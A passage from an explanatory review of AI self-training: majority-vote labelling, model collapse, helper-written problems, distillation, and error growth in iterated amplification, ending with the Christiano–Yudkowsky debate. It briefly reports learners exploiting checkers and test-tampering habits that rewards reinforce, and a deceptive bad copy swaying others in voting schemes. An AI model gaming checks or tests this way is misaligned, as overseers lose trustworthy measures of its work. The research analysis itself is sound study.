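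One answer per problem is too unreliable for such a comparison. When Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model this way twice on the same 200 problems, it seemed to learn six and lose nine. They therefore sampled 128 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if the model got roughly half right, with a margin so that small fluctuations wouldn't change the problem's status. The counts below compare the model after each round with the model before training.

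| | Vote: accuracy | Vote: learned | Vote: lost | Known answers: accuracy | Known answers: learned | Known answers: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.0% | – | – | 55.0% | – | – |
| Round 1 | 58.6% | 57 | 33 | 59.0% | 83 | 48 |
| Round 2 | 60.5% | 119 | 59 | 59.1% | 123 | 98 |
| Round 3 | 59.0% | 145 | 88 | 60.6% | 149 | 106 |

When an untrained model was compared with itself using the same number of tests, it typically appeared to learn ten problems and lose eight, so most of the changes are real. Accuracy on 60 of the 88 problems lost under voting fell by more than the largest change in any of these comparisons. As in the voting formula, overall accuracy rose while the model got worse at many problems.

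However, wrong labels cannot be the main cause of the losses. The model lost even more problems when it trained on known answers, although every solution used in that training had the right final answer. Over 90% of the majority labels were also right. The test problems were not among the training problems, so the losses must have come through shared weights. Some losses were temporary. By the end, the model trained with voting could again solve 19 problems it had lost.

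Xu and colleagues had predicted that the model would lose the ability to solve more problems where the majority votes were less reliable. When it trained on AIME problems, only 26% to 30% of the majority labels were right, yet it could still solve every problem it had solved before training. There were only eight of these, so few losses were possible.

Voting was also less consistent from run to run. On a smaller set of 175 problems, three voting runs changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points, while three runs with known answers gained between 5.6 and 6.9 points.

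Agreement among samples can even improve while the model breaks down, so a developer who watches only the votes can miss the failure. Xu and colleagues also used the vote as a reward on hard problems, and the model ended up repeating itself endlessly in all three runs. In one run, the share of correct majority labels rose from 78% to 85% between two rounds, and the samples agreed more often. Over the same period, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

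### Does the loop add new abilities?

A model that gets better at single attempts after self-training may only be giving answers it could already find, but more often. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) proposes testing this by giving the original model many attempts and checking whether the trained model solves any problems the original could not. Strozzi calls the result compounding if the trained model solves such problems or its gains accelerate, and amplification if neither happens.

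The tasks were to write a short program that transforms text, given two examples of the transformation. An exact interpreter, the loop's outside signal, ran each program on further examples and kept those that worked. These are the shares of tasks for which a 4-billion-parameter model found a correct program:

| | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
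|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model does better with eight attempts but worse with 64, and the result at 64 held in all four training runs. Polarisation can produce this pattern. Suppose a model solves one task in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 50% and 0%. The average chance of success within eight attempts rises from 36% to 50%, but within 64 attempts it falls from 86% to 50%.

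The gains also shrank, from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on easier tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on harder ones. Strozzi suggests that the exact interpreter may explain the lack of new abilities, since it confirms only programs the model already writes and gives the model no reason to explore. The experiment also ran for only two rounds. Strozzi cites ProRL, which used much longer reinforcement learning and reported that the trained model solved problems the original never did, but warns that some problems appear unsolved only because the model made too few attempts.

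Xu and colleagues found a similar limit. Before self-training, Qwen3-8B solved 22 AIME problems at most five times each in 1,408 attempts per problem. Each run of self-training clearly improved results on at most two of these problems, whether it used votes or known answers. Training the model to imitate solutions from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, improved results on between eight and eleven. For the ten problems that the model had never solved, the numbers were too small to tell the methods apart.

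The video-game results look more like compounding, because performance improved more in the second round than in the first, and the share of tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 84% to 100%. But the formula for filters with outside information also predicts accelerating gains from a low start, without any new ability. For the four tasks that the earlier model failed in all 32 attempts, Zhou and colleagues estimate that 25 to 35 attempts by that model would match one by the trained model, so the earlier model could probably already solve these tasks occasionally.

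If most of the gain comes from existing ability, a loop may not need an outside check on its answers. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026), a small Gemma model wrote its own questions from a list of topic names, which was the only outside signal. It kept a question only if it reached the same answer again from scratch and after rewording the question. Its accuracy on MMLU rose by 10.2 points. This filter cannot catch a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

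### Model collapse

A loop can also degrade without any filter. Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to this in 2024, calling it model collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises the research as showing that repeated training on generated data gradually removes rare cases and reduces diversity. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 items a model produces. A sample of 1,000 items will miss it 37% of the time. If the next model copies the frequencies in a sample that missed the phrase, neither it nor its successors will ever produce it.

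When a model trains on its own earlier outputs, the result depends heavily on whether each round's new data replace the old data or are added to them. Suppose each round estimates an average from n fresh samples of the previous model's output, and each sample has variance σ². If the samples replace the old data, every round adds σ²/n to the variance of the estimate, so the variance reaches 10σ²/n after ten rounds. If they are added to the old data, round t contributes 1/t of the total data and adds σ²/(nt²) to the variance. The variance is then 1.55σ²/n after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65σ²/n. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) and Kazdan and colleagues (2025) also found that replacing and accumulating data can lead to very different results, though later theory shows that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions.

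Keeping the real data limits the damage but doesn't make the model better than its first version. Repeated training can still remove some of the noise in the original labels, as *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) shows for linear models, but later rounds also remove some of the true signal. The earlier ridge-regression example roughly illustrates this, although the paper studies a different form of regularisation. In that example, one round keeps 91% of a strong component and 9% of a weak one. Two rounds keep 83% and 0.8%, which helps if the weak component is mostly noise. After ten rounds, only 39% of the strong component remains.

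Lasting improvement requires new information, which a filter can supply. According to *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), repeated training with a filter converges to the values the filter favours, and the influence of the original data fades. A filter with a small bias may therefore help at first and do harm later. Suppose the true value is 0, the model's estimate is −1 and the filter favours values around +1. If each round halves the distance between the estimate and the filter's value, the estimate goes from −1 to 0, then to 0.5 and 0.75. The first round removes the error, and each later round adds error in the opposite direction.

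A filter can also be too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that check generated data against only their own partial data. Such a filter rejects valid examples of kinds missing from that data, so selection meant to prevent collapse makes the model's output less diverse with each round.

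## Helpers that choose the tasks or guide only early training

A helper can influence training without supplying any targets or scores, by choosing which problems the learner practises on. If something reliable judges the answers, a badly chosen problem mostly wastes training. In the reinforcement learning described earlier, a group of answers that all get the same mark gives no signal. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under most existing methods, a learner gains nothing from questions it always fails or always solves.

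If the learner solves a problem with probability p, all n answers in a group get the same mark with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight answers, that probability is under 1% when p is 0.5 but 92% when p is 0.01. A helper that sets problems this hard wastes about nine in ten groups, but it doesn't teach the learner anything false.

That changes if the helper also writes the answers, because its mistakes then end up in the answer key. It can also change if some problems have no definite answer.

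### Problems labelled by an interpreter

In *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), the model proposes training tasks but does not label them. Qwen3-4B wrote short programs in Lua and predicted each one's output four times. An interpreter ran the programs, and those the model had mispredicted at least once joined the training set, with the interpreter's output as the label. In the first round, the model mispredicted 84% to 93% of its programs at least once, depending on the run, but none of those mistakes reached the labels.

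The model's accuracy on a new test of 2,340 programs rose from 8.3% to 16.7% over three rounds. It trained on correct outputs instead of rewards, so it could learn even from programs it had never predicted correctly. An earlier version that rewarded the model's own attempts had barely improved.

The gain is small compared with the score of at least 47.3% that the untrained model could already reach when allowed to reason before answering. It is also unclear whether the improved models chose better programs. Training once on the same number of programs from the untrained model gave 14.6%, and the uncertainty interval for the 2.1-point difference includes zero.

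### Problems with no right answer

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested what happens when nothing screens the problems. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote programs and learned to predict their output. In the Python version, a gate ran each program twice and admitted it only if it finished and printed the same thing both times. The second version used a tiny language in which every valid expression has exactly one output. These are the accuracies, with ranges where several runs differed:

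| Answers scored by | Python, gate | Python, no gate | Tiny language, gate | Tiny language, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14% | 14% | 53% | 53% |
| True output | 71% | 0.2–0.6% | 61% | 50–58% |
| Agreement among samples | 67% | 0.2–0.7% | 60–63% | 18–38% |

In the tiny language, with true outputs as the standard, removing the gate left the learner about where it started because bad problems wasted the training, as expected. In Python, the learner lost nearly all its ability even though an interpreter supplied the answers. Some programs print something different each time, for example by listing a set in arbitrary order, so no prediction of their output is reliably right. Zhu and Kang's random answer keys had also pushed a model below its starting accuracy.

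Scoring by agreement made the gate necessary in both languages. Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of invalid Python programs through. Accuracy was 67.4% with none admitted, 65.1% with 20% admitted and 0.4% with 40% admitted. At 40%, the gate's Youden index was still 0.6. They attribute the collapse to feedback, since invalid programs in the training pool also change what the model proposes next.

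Many systems reward the problem-writer based only on how often the learner solves each new problem. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that problem-writers trained this way drift toward artificially complex problems that teach the learner little.

### Do the answers have to be right?

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) rewarded the writer for the learner's progress instead. The writer and learner were both copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The writer produced maths problems with answers, and the learner trained on them for a few steps. The writer's reward was how much the learner's accuracy rose on real problems that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts. This takes a lot of compute because every reward requires training a learner, and *GASP* (2026) notes that the signal can be sparse or noisy when the target problems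 are very hard.

Sundaram and colleagues then trained fresh learners on the generated problems, followed by real hard problems from the MATH dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the generated problems and their answers. "Variety" estimates how many different kinds of problem a set effectively contains.

| Practice problems | Well-posed | Correct answers | Variety | Hard problems solved within 32 attempts |
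|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 9.6% |
| From a writer rewarded for moderate difficulty | 63.5% | 55.5% | 11 | 14.1% |
| From a writer rewarded for progress | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32 | 19.1% |
| Best sets found while training that writer | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28 | 18.9% |
| 128 real MATH problems | – | – | – | 21.8% |

About two-thirds of the problems in the best sets lacked a correct answer, but learners trained on them came within three points of those trained on real problems. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that well-posed questions matter more than correct solutions.

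The table supports only part of that. Correct answers were not essential. But the writer rewarded for moderate difficulty produced problems that were almost as well-posed as the best sets, with more correct answers, and its learners did worse, so well-posedness can't explain the difference. Variety might, as Sundaram and colleagues also suggest. They didn't test the effect of correct answers directly, by correcting the answers while keeping the questions the same. Results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 4 to 8 points for the generated sets.

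Wrong answers may have done little harm because the learner seldom gave the same ones. If no attempt matches a wrong answer key, none is rewarded for correctness, and the learner gets little from the problem. The learners also later trained on real problems with correct answers. A wrong key would be more dangerous if it contained a mistake that the learner itself tends to make, as Zhu and Kang found.

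That danger is relevant to *Question Begets Question* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a stronger helper, GPT-5-mini, wrote both problems and answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In each of 20 rounds, GPT-5-mini wrote variants of problems that the learner had solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts. A variant might ask for the radius of a triangle's inscribed circle instead of its area.

After 6,000 such problems, the learner solved 16.5% of recent AIME questions, compared with 14.4% after training on the same problems in random order. When the variants came from problems the learner had solved only 1 to 7 times, it solved 11.4%, no better than the 11.5% from reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. So the extra training had almost no benefit when the starting problems were poorly chosen. The benefit of the ordering is less certain, because each figure comes from one trained model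 tested on 60 questions.

Bao and colleagues don't report how many of the helper's answers were wrong. Their selection rule kept a variant only if the learner's answer matched the helper's in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. The rule removes wrong answers that the learner never gives, which would mostly have been harmless, but keeps those it sometimes gives, which training then reinforces.

### Unchecked help as context

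A generated problem can also serve as a worked example. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a model write an easier "stepping-stone" problem, solve it, and then attempt the original with the worked solution in view. The solver's weights never changed. Nobody checked the intermediate solutions, and Hu and colleagues don't report how many were wrong.

With gpt-oss-120b on a hard maths benchmark, one stepping stone raised average accuracy from 69.8% to 72.8%. Across three benchmarks, the best of 20 stepping stones for each problem raised accuracy by 13%, while some others made the solver less accurate than it was alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that the harmful ones were misleading or had wrong solutions. Picking the best one required knowing the answer to the original problem, so a user could not get the full 13%.

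*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used stepping stones in training. The learner answers the original problem alone, and a frozen copy of the same model, which is shown solved stepping stones, grades each token. Showing the frozen copy the majority answer to the original problem instead would have given it a correct answer for only about half of the 9,218 problems where Qwen3-4B was unsure. On 28% of these problems, no answer was shared by half of the model's attempts, and on 31% of the rest, the most common answer was wrong.

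The model's answers agreed more often on the easier problems (77% of attempts on average, against 54%), and the method kept only those problems with at least 75% agreement. Without long reasoning, average accuracy across five benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 54.2%. A learner taught by a frozen copy that saw correct solutions to the original problems reached 46.3%. That comparison favours the stepping stones because the frozen copy's learners wrote attempts of at most 1,024 tokens, against 4,096 for Chen and colleagues. With equal lengths on another model, Gemma 4 E4B, the two methods performed about the same.

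The help can be vaguer still. In Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *B-OPSD*, the model writes a "problem brief" listing relevant principles and likely pitfalls, without solving the problem. A frozen copy reads the brief while grading the learner's text. The researchers neither verified the briefs nor measured how many contained mistakes, but they did try sources that should be more accurate:

| Source of the briefs for Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
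|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 51.5% | 23.1% |
| The untrained model itself | 56.4% | 27.2% |
| A larger model, Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 27.8% |
| Written with the correct solution in view | 56.4% | 27.5% |
| Recent versions of the learner | 57.5% | 28.6% |

Better-informed briefs added at most 0.6 points. Each benchmark has only 30 problems, and the figures are the best of four checkpoints, so even the one-point advantage of the learner's own recent briefs may be noise. Mistakes in a brief may matter little because the learner copies only the changes the brief makes to the frozen copy's probabilities. But the main runs used forward KL, which passed on errors far more readily than reverse KL in experiments by Li and colleagues. Accuracy scores alone would not show whether the learner picked up particular mistakes.

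### How a learner can pass a flawed guide

In these distillation methods, the learner imitates the frozen copy for the whole run. If a reliable reward is available, a developer can instead use imitation to get training started and then phase it out. A simple objective for this is

average reward − λ × KL(learner ‖ guide)

where λ sets the strength of the imitation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The learner that maximises this objective has

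odds of a right answer = guide's odds × e^(1/λ)

If a guide is right only 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), the best learner is right 23% of the time with λ = 1, 45% with λ = 0.5, and 94% with λ = 0.2. The guide's mistakes hold the learner back however long it trains if λ stays at 1, but the reward eventually outweighs them if λ shrinks toward zero.

Well before language models, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher*, using tasks that require a series of decisions, such as parsing a sentence. At a given step, their learner tried different choices, finished the sequence itself or let the guide finish it, and judged each choice by the final result. Even with a poor guide, the learner is guaranteed to approach a point where changing any single decision would not help.

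In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues added an imitation term to the reward objective and adjusted its weight during training. With several specialist guides, a new game-playing agent needed about a tenth of the steps to match one trained from scratch, then surpassed that agent's final score by 42%. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues reduced the weight as the learner's score approached the guide's.

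Language-model training often relies on a helper in a similar way, mostly in the early stages. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues starts with the helper's labels alone and then shifts weight to the learner's own answers. On MATH, Sundaram and colleagues used their generated problems for only the first 64 steps, and accuracy kept rising after the switch to real problems. In iterated amplification, answers composed from many model calls could provide a warm start for reinforcement learning.

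### What early guidance can leave behind

The formula for the odds describes the best possible learner, but a real learner has to find the right answer by sampling it. If the guide never gives that answer, the answer's odds are zero for any positive λ. Removing the imitation term later does not help, because the learner no longer tries the answer, so the reward cannot reinforce it.

Very rare answers are almost as hard to recover, because reinforcement learning starts slowly when right answers are rare. The guarantee from Chang and colleagues has a related limit. A learner can reach a point where no single change helps, although changing several decisions together would.

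Early imitation can also introduce a bad habit that later rewards strengthen, like the test-tampering in the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues.

A helper that only chooses problems can also narrow exploration. Sundaram and colleagues rewarded three problem-writing models for writing moderately difficult problems. The variety of problems fell steadily as the models' rewards rose, and one model's problems led to little or no progress on any of the three datasets.

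Removing good guidance partway through training can also hurt the learner. When Sundaram and colleagues trained learners first on real, correctly answered MATH problems and then only on hard problems from two other collections, accuracy jumped early and then crashed. Mixing the two kinds of problems throughout was more stable and led to higher final accuracy. Pu and colleagues kept their Python gate strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of invalid programs. By step 500, accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% when the gate stayed strict throughout. But admitting 5% from the start had lowered accuracy by less than one point, so part of this gap may be due to chance.

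### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

If a helper can label only easy problems reliably, a developer can train the learner on those and hope that it generalises to harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Hard questions are also more expensive to label and more likely to be labelled wrongly, so easy data can be the better choice. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained a reward model on the easier levels of MATH and used it to improve answers on the harder levels, where judging a solution can be easier than writing one.

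More recent results on very hard problems show a smaller effect. Sundaram and colleagues added the 6,750 problems of the official MATH training set, most of them easier, to their hard training problems. The share of new hard problems that the learner solved within 32 attempts rose from 9.6% to 22.0%, but its accuracy on single attempts rose only from 0.5% to 2.7%. The hard training problems also came with correct answers, so this isn't a pure test of easy-to-hard generalisation.

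Bao and colleagues tested their final model on 499 older AIME problems that the learner had failed in all 16 attempts before reinforcement learning, and that were never used as starting points for variants. Accuracy rose from 0% to 5.3%, but an earlier stage of supervised training had included worked solutions to at least 457 of these problems. The starting figure is also artificially low, because the selection includes some problems that the learner could sometimes solve but happened to fail every time. The learner has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts at a problem it solves 5% of the time. When Sundaram and colleagues gave their untrained model 32 new attempts at MATH problems it had failed 128 times, it solved 7.5% of them.

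## How errors grow or shrink in iterated amplification

A developer who has reliable answers only to easy questions can try to combine them into answers to harder ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed doing this repeatedly, which it called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of the current model and combines the replies. The model then trains on the combined answers so that it can give them in a single call. In the next round, its copies can handle harder sub-questions, so the person and the copies together can answer harder questions.

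The helper here is the current model plus the person, and the learner is the model's next version. Nothing outside this loop checks the answers to the hard questions, so a mistake in one round can spread through the training data of every later round.

### How one round works

Because human time is expensive, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate the person. Four processes run at once:

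1. The person answers some questions with the model's help, and the program records every sub-question, reply and final answer.
2. The imitator trains to predict the person's decisions, meaning which sub-questions to ask and how to combine the replies.
3. The imitator takes the person's place and, again with the model's help, answers many more questions.
4. The model trains on these questions and answers.

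At first the model answers at random, so it can only learn answers that the person finds without help. Once it has learned those, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and the range of questions the model can learn to answer keeps growing.

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, a rule sends each of 64 items to another position, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. To find where an item is after 20 applications, the program asks the model where it is after 10, then where an item starting from that position would be after 10 more. The program splits each question only once, and the model answers the two halves directly, using what it learned from shorter questions.

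The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, but it used about twice as much computation per question. The program had to split questions only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

Errors can enter in three places. The model may answer a sub-question wrongly, the person or the imitator may decompose a question badly, and the training step may fail to reproduce the combined answers. In the list task, the model was always less accurate than the combined answers it was trained to imitate. Those combined answers were slightly less accurate than the model's answers to questions one level simpler, because each required several of the simpler answers to be right.

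These small losses can add up. An answer about 32 or more applications depends on 16 answers about two or three applications. If the model got 1% of those wrong, independently, and nothing else went wrong, the final answer would be wrong 15% of the time.

A decomposition can also catch errors. In another task, the model had to find the shortest path between two points in a network. When it suggested a next point, the program looked up whether that point was connected to the current one and rejected it if not. The lookup used the network's actual connections, so its result was correct even when the model was wrong.

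Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't show whether people could split real questions this well. Hubinger (2020) explains in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that if the model imitated perfectly, the scheme would approach a huge tree of people consulting one another. Iterated amplification won't solve a problem that requires a flash of insight such a tree can't reproduce.

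### Ten parts and three votes

Suppose a question splits into ten parts, and the whole answer is right only if every part is. If the model gets each part wrong with probability e, independently, then

error of the whole = 1 − (1 − e)¹⁰

Suppose an answer is built from ten smaller answers, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and a single error makes the whole answer wrong. The whole answer is then wrong 9.6% of the time. If the next model reproduces these answers exactly, and ten of them are combined in the same way in the following round, the error rate rises to 63%.

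A majority vote can prevent this. If three copies answer each part, the error per part is at most 3e² − 2e³, the same formula as for majority-vote self-labelling. When e is 1%, this comes to 0.03% per part and 0.3% for the whole, so the combined answer is more reliable than a single call to the model. When e is 5%, it comes to 0.7% per part and 7% for the whole, which is worse than a single call.

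When e is small, the error of the whole is roughly 10 × 3e², or 30e². This is less than e when e is below 1/30, or 3.3%. (The exact formula puts the break-even point at 3.5%.) Errors below it shrink from round to round, and errors above it grow:

| Starting error | Votes per part | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 3 | 0.3% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
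| 3% | 3 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 3 | 7.0% | 13% | 39% | 98% |

More votes raise the break-even point. With five copies answering each part, a 5% error rate per copy gives a 1.2% error rate for the whole task, and the break-even point is about 11%. As long as the errors are independent and the right answer is the most common one, a developer can make the vote as reliable as necessary by running more copies.

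Training also adds errors, which the table leaves out. If each round of training adds an error rate of d, an error rate of e becomes roughly 30e² + d after the next round. With d at 0.5%, an error rate that starts below about 2.8% settles near 0.6%. If d is above about 0.8%, three votes can't stop the error rate from growing, however accurate the first model is.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies the same principle without retraining. A system that gets 1% of its steps wrong would be expected to fail after about 100 steps. The paper's system completed more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, without a mistake. It did this by splitting the puzzle into minimal steps, having copies of the model vote on each step, and flagging suspicious replies. The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each step is tiny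 and the copies' answers are easy to compare.

### Errors that every copy makes

Voting removes only the mistakes that copies make independently. Copies of one model have the same weights and often the same blind spots, so they will make some of the same mistakes.

Let s be the share of errors that all copies make together. A vote can't remove these, so with three votes and a small e,

error of the whole ≈ 10 × s × e + 30 × (1 − s)² × e²

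The first term alone is larger than e once s exceeds one-tenth, and extra votes don't reduce it. With e at 1%, the whole answer is wrong about 0.8% of the time if the copies share 5% of their errors, and 2.2% of the time if they share 20%. For a question with m parts, the limit on s is 1/m, so the more parts a question is split into, the smaller the share of errors the copies can have in common.

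Even staying under one-tenth may not be enough for long. Voting does not remove a shared error, so it becomes a consistent error in the training data, and the next model's copies are likely to share it too. In the 5% example, the shared errors affect 0.05% of parts at the start, 0.5% of whole answers after one round and 5% after two. The total error falls from 1% to 0.8% in the first round, then rises to about 5% in the second, so a developer who stopped measuring after the first round would conclude that the scheme was working.

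*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) expresses the loss from shared errors as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. With ρ at 0.3, eight attempts count as only 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts would count as more than 3.3. Asking each copy to use a different strategy did not fix this on competition mathematics.

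Letting a model reason before it answers may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, kept the models' weights the same and switched reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Giving more weight to confident answers did not beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. On hard science questions, small models can lose more than they gain by voting. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered their accuracy on most of the questions.

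These studies used difficult questions, whereas amplification is supposed to give the model easier ones. The share of common errors may therefore be lower, but with ten parts it would have to be very low.

### Voting when good answers differ

Counting matching answers works for arithmetic but not for questions with many good answers, such as which of two transit plans is better. In 2016, Christiano proposed a more general kind of vote called reliability amplification. Three copies of a mostly reliable model discuss the question and each propose an answer. Each copy then approves or rejects every proposal, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most approvals.

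Suppose each of three copies has a small probability ε of behaving badly. The chance that two or more do so is about 3ε², which is negligible, and the chance that exactly one does is about 3ε. If the two good copies can't recognise the bad copy's proposal, it wins a third of the time, and the failure rate is still ε. If they recognise it often enough that it wins only a sixth of the time, the failure rate falls to ε/2. Using three copies therefore helps only to the extent that the good copies can recognise good answers.

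The copies also need to be able to agree. In Christiano's example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks an answer at random. If the good copies can't recognize one another's answers as good, they can't single out the bad one, and the failure rate can't fall below 1%. For a task with many steps, the copies must also agree on a plan that all of them understand. Otherwise the group commits to one copy's plan at the first step and can't continue if that copy later fails.

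The copies' abilities must also be roughly balanced. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others could persuade them, or sway the choice between two good proposals toward the one with a flaw they can't detect. Using three copies instead of one also raises the chance that at least one is bad.

Discussion also leaves each copy with less time for the question itself. Reliability amplification therefore costs some capability, while splitting questions adds capability but costs reliability. Suppose one step of splitting adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while one step of reliability amplification subtracts Δ from capability and divides the failure rate by R. Christiano's condition for both to improve over time is

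Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, suppose splitting adds 10 points of capability and multiplies the failure rate by 10, while reliability amplification subtracts 5 points and divides the failure rate by 100. With base-10 logarithms, the left side is 10 and the right side is 2.5. Two steps of splitting and one of reliability amplification then add 15 points and leave the failure rate unchanged. If reliability amplification only halved the failure rate, the right side would be about 17. Reversing the tenfold increase in failures from one step of splitting would then take more than three steps of reliability amplification, which would remove more capability than the splitting had added.

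Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that some procedure would meet this condition. It is easiest to meet when reliability amplification turns a failure rate of ε into something like ε², as in the calculation with ten parts and three votes, because the condition then holds whenever the starting rate is small enough.

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a related method in which copies of a model vote on whether to accept an answer, and the model generates a new one if too few approve. In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and was then given a scripted objection asserting a wrong answer. It gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 attempts. Individual copies approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six copies voting on each answer, 15.6% of the accepted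 answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of a single attempt.

Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can be made as low as desired if some good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad one. Good answers don't have to be common or identical. But a developer can't check this condition for every possible answer, and a single bad answer that the copies approve at a higher rate than any good one would violate it. Some wrong answers in the test were approved more often than others, so they made up more of the answers that passed.

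### Inputs that fail almost every time

Reliability amplification assumes that failures are rare on every input. If the model usually fails on an input, voting can make it fail even more often, as in self-labelling. This objection is serious because most systematic errors in labels, rewards and imitated outputs are of this kind.

Christiano treats such inputs as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. The aim is to make them harder to encounter by splitting up the input so that no copy sees all of it. Suppose the model fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. If each copy reads only one word and answers questions about that word alone, the group may be able to work out the meaning of the sentence without any copy reading the phrase. Christiano later concluded that this method could not work on its own.

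Learning from rewards may tolerate more overseer errors than imitation does. If an overseer fails 1% of the time and scores range from 0 to 1, the failures change an answer's average score by at most 0.01, which shouldn't be enough to make a terrible answer look good. This argument fails if the learner can cause the failures, as learners did with exploitable checkers.

### Yudkowsky's objections

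The ten-part calculation assumes that the whole answer is right whenever all the parts are. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, denied that anything similar holds for the most important property, whether the system pursues what its developers intend. He argued that if well-meaning people each carry out one step of a computation that none of them understands, their good intentions don't affect what the computation does.

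In replies published alongside the objections, Christiano said that he was not relying on such a principle. He thinks a system goes wrong because something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak models that don't do this, combine them without introducing it, and repeat. When a commenter accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure toward bad behaviour, he answered that removing it was the goal.

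Yudkowsky also pointed out that amplification lacks an outside signal. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, resembles amplification because it improved by training a network on the results of a search that used the network. But AlphaGo had an outside signal, since the rules of Go determine who won. Yudkowsky then imagined a Go network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, and a series of networks trained to reach the same conclusions faster. If running longer stopped helping at some point, the series would stop improving, and nothing in the training would reveal it. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than a person with unlimited time to think, but he expected that such a person would reach good enough answers.

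Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how far thinking can be divided. Yudkowsky asked how copies that start out knowing only arithmetic, and work for one day each, could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. Christiano considered this an empirical question and hoped to find simple tasks on which they would predict different results.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed partly about which imitation errors matter. Yudkowsky accepted that a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but wanted to know how quickly trustworthiness declines as the copy gets worse. He thought a slightly less intelligent copy would probably be fine, but one that people couldn't tell apart from the original in conversation might not be, since it could differ in ways they can't detect. Christiano agreed that the copies would be imperfect and expected many mistakes, but hoped to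 make those mistakes harmless by having a stronger overseer examine each model's reasoning and by training specifically against the worst cases.

Redundancy can also become impractical. Christiano once suggested training a large group of predictors and removing any that proved unfaithful. Yudkowsky estimated that, with a million predictors, this might require 14 million samples of a person thinking for a day. Christiano thought that far fewer would do, but he had already become pessimistic about the approach and considered even a tenfold slowdown almost enough to rule it out. Taking three votes per part adds much less work, since it triples the number of model calls needed to produce the training answers and the trained model still answers in one call.

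### Composed labels in practice

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a scheme close to iterated amplification in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. The model answers the parts of a harder problem, a fixed rule usually combines the answers into a label for the whole problem, and the model trains on these labels before the next round. The researchers supplied the decompositions, and the model gave one answer per part, without voting.

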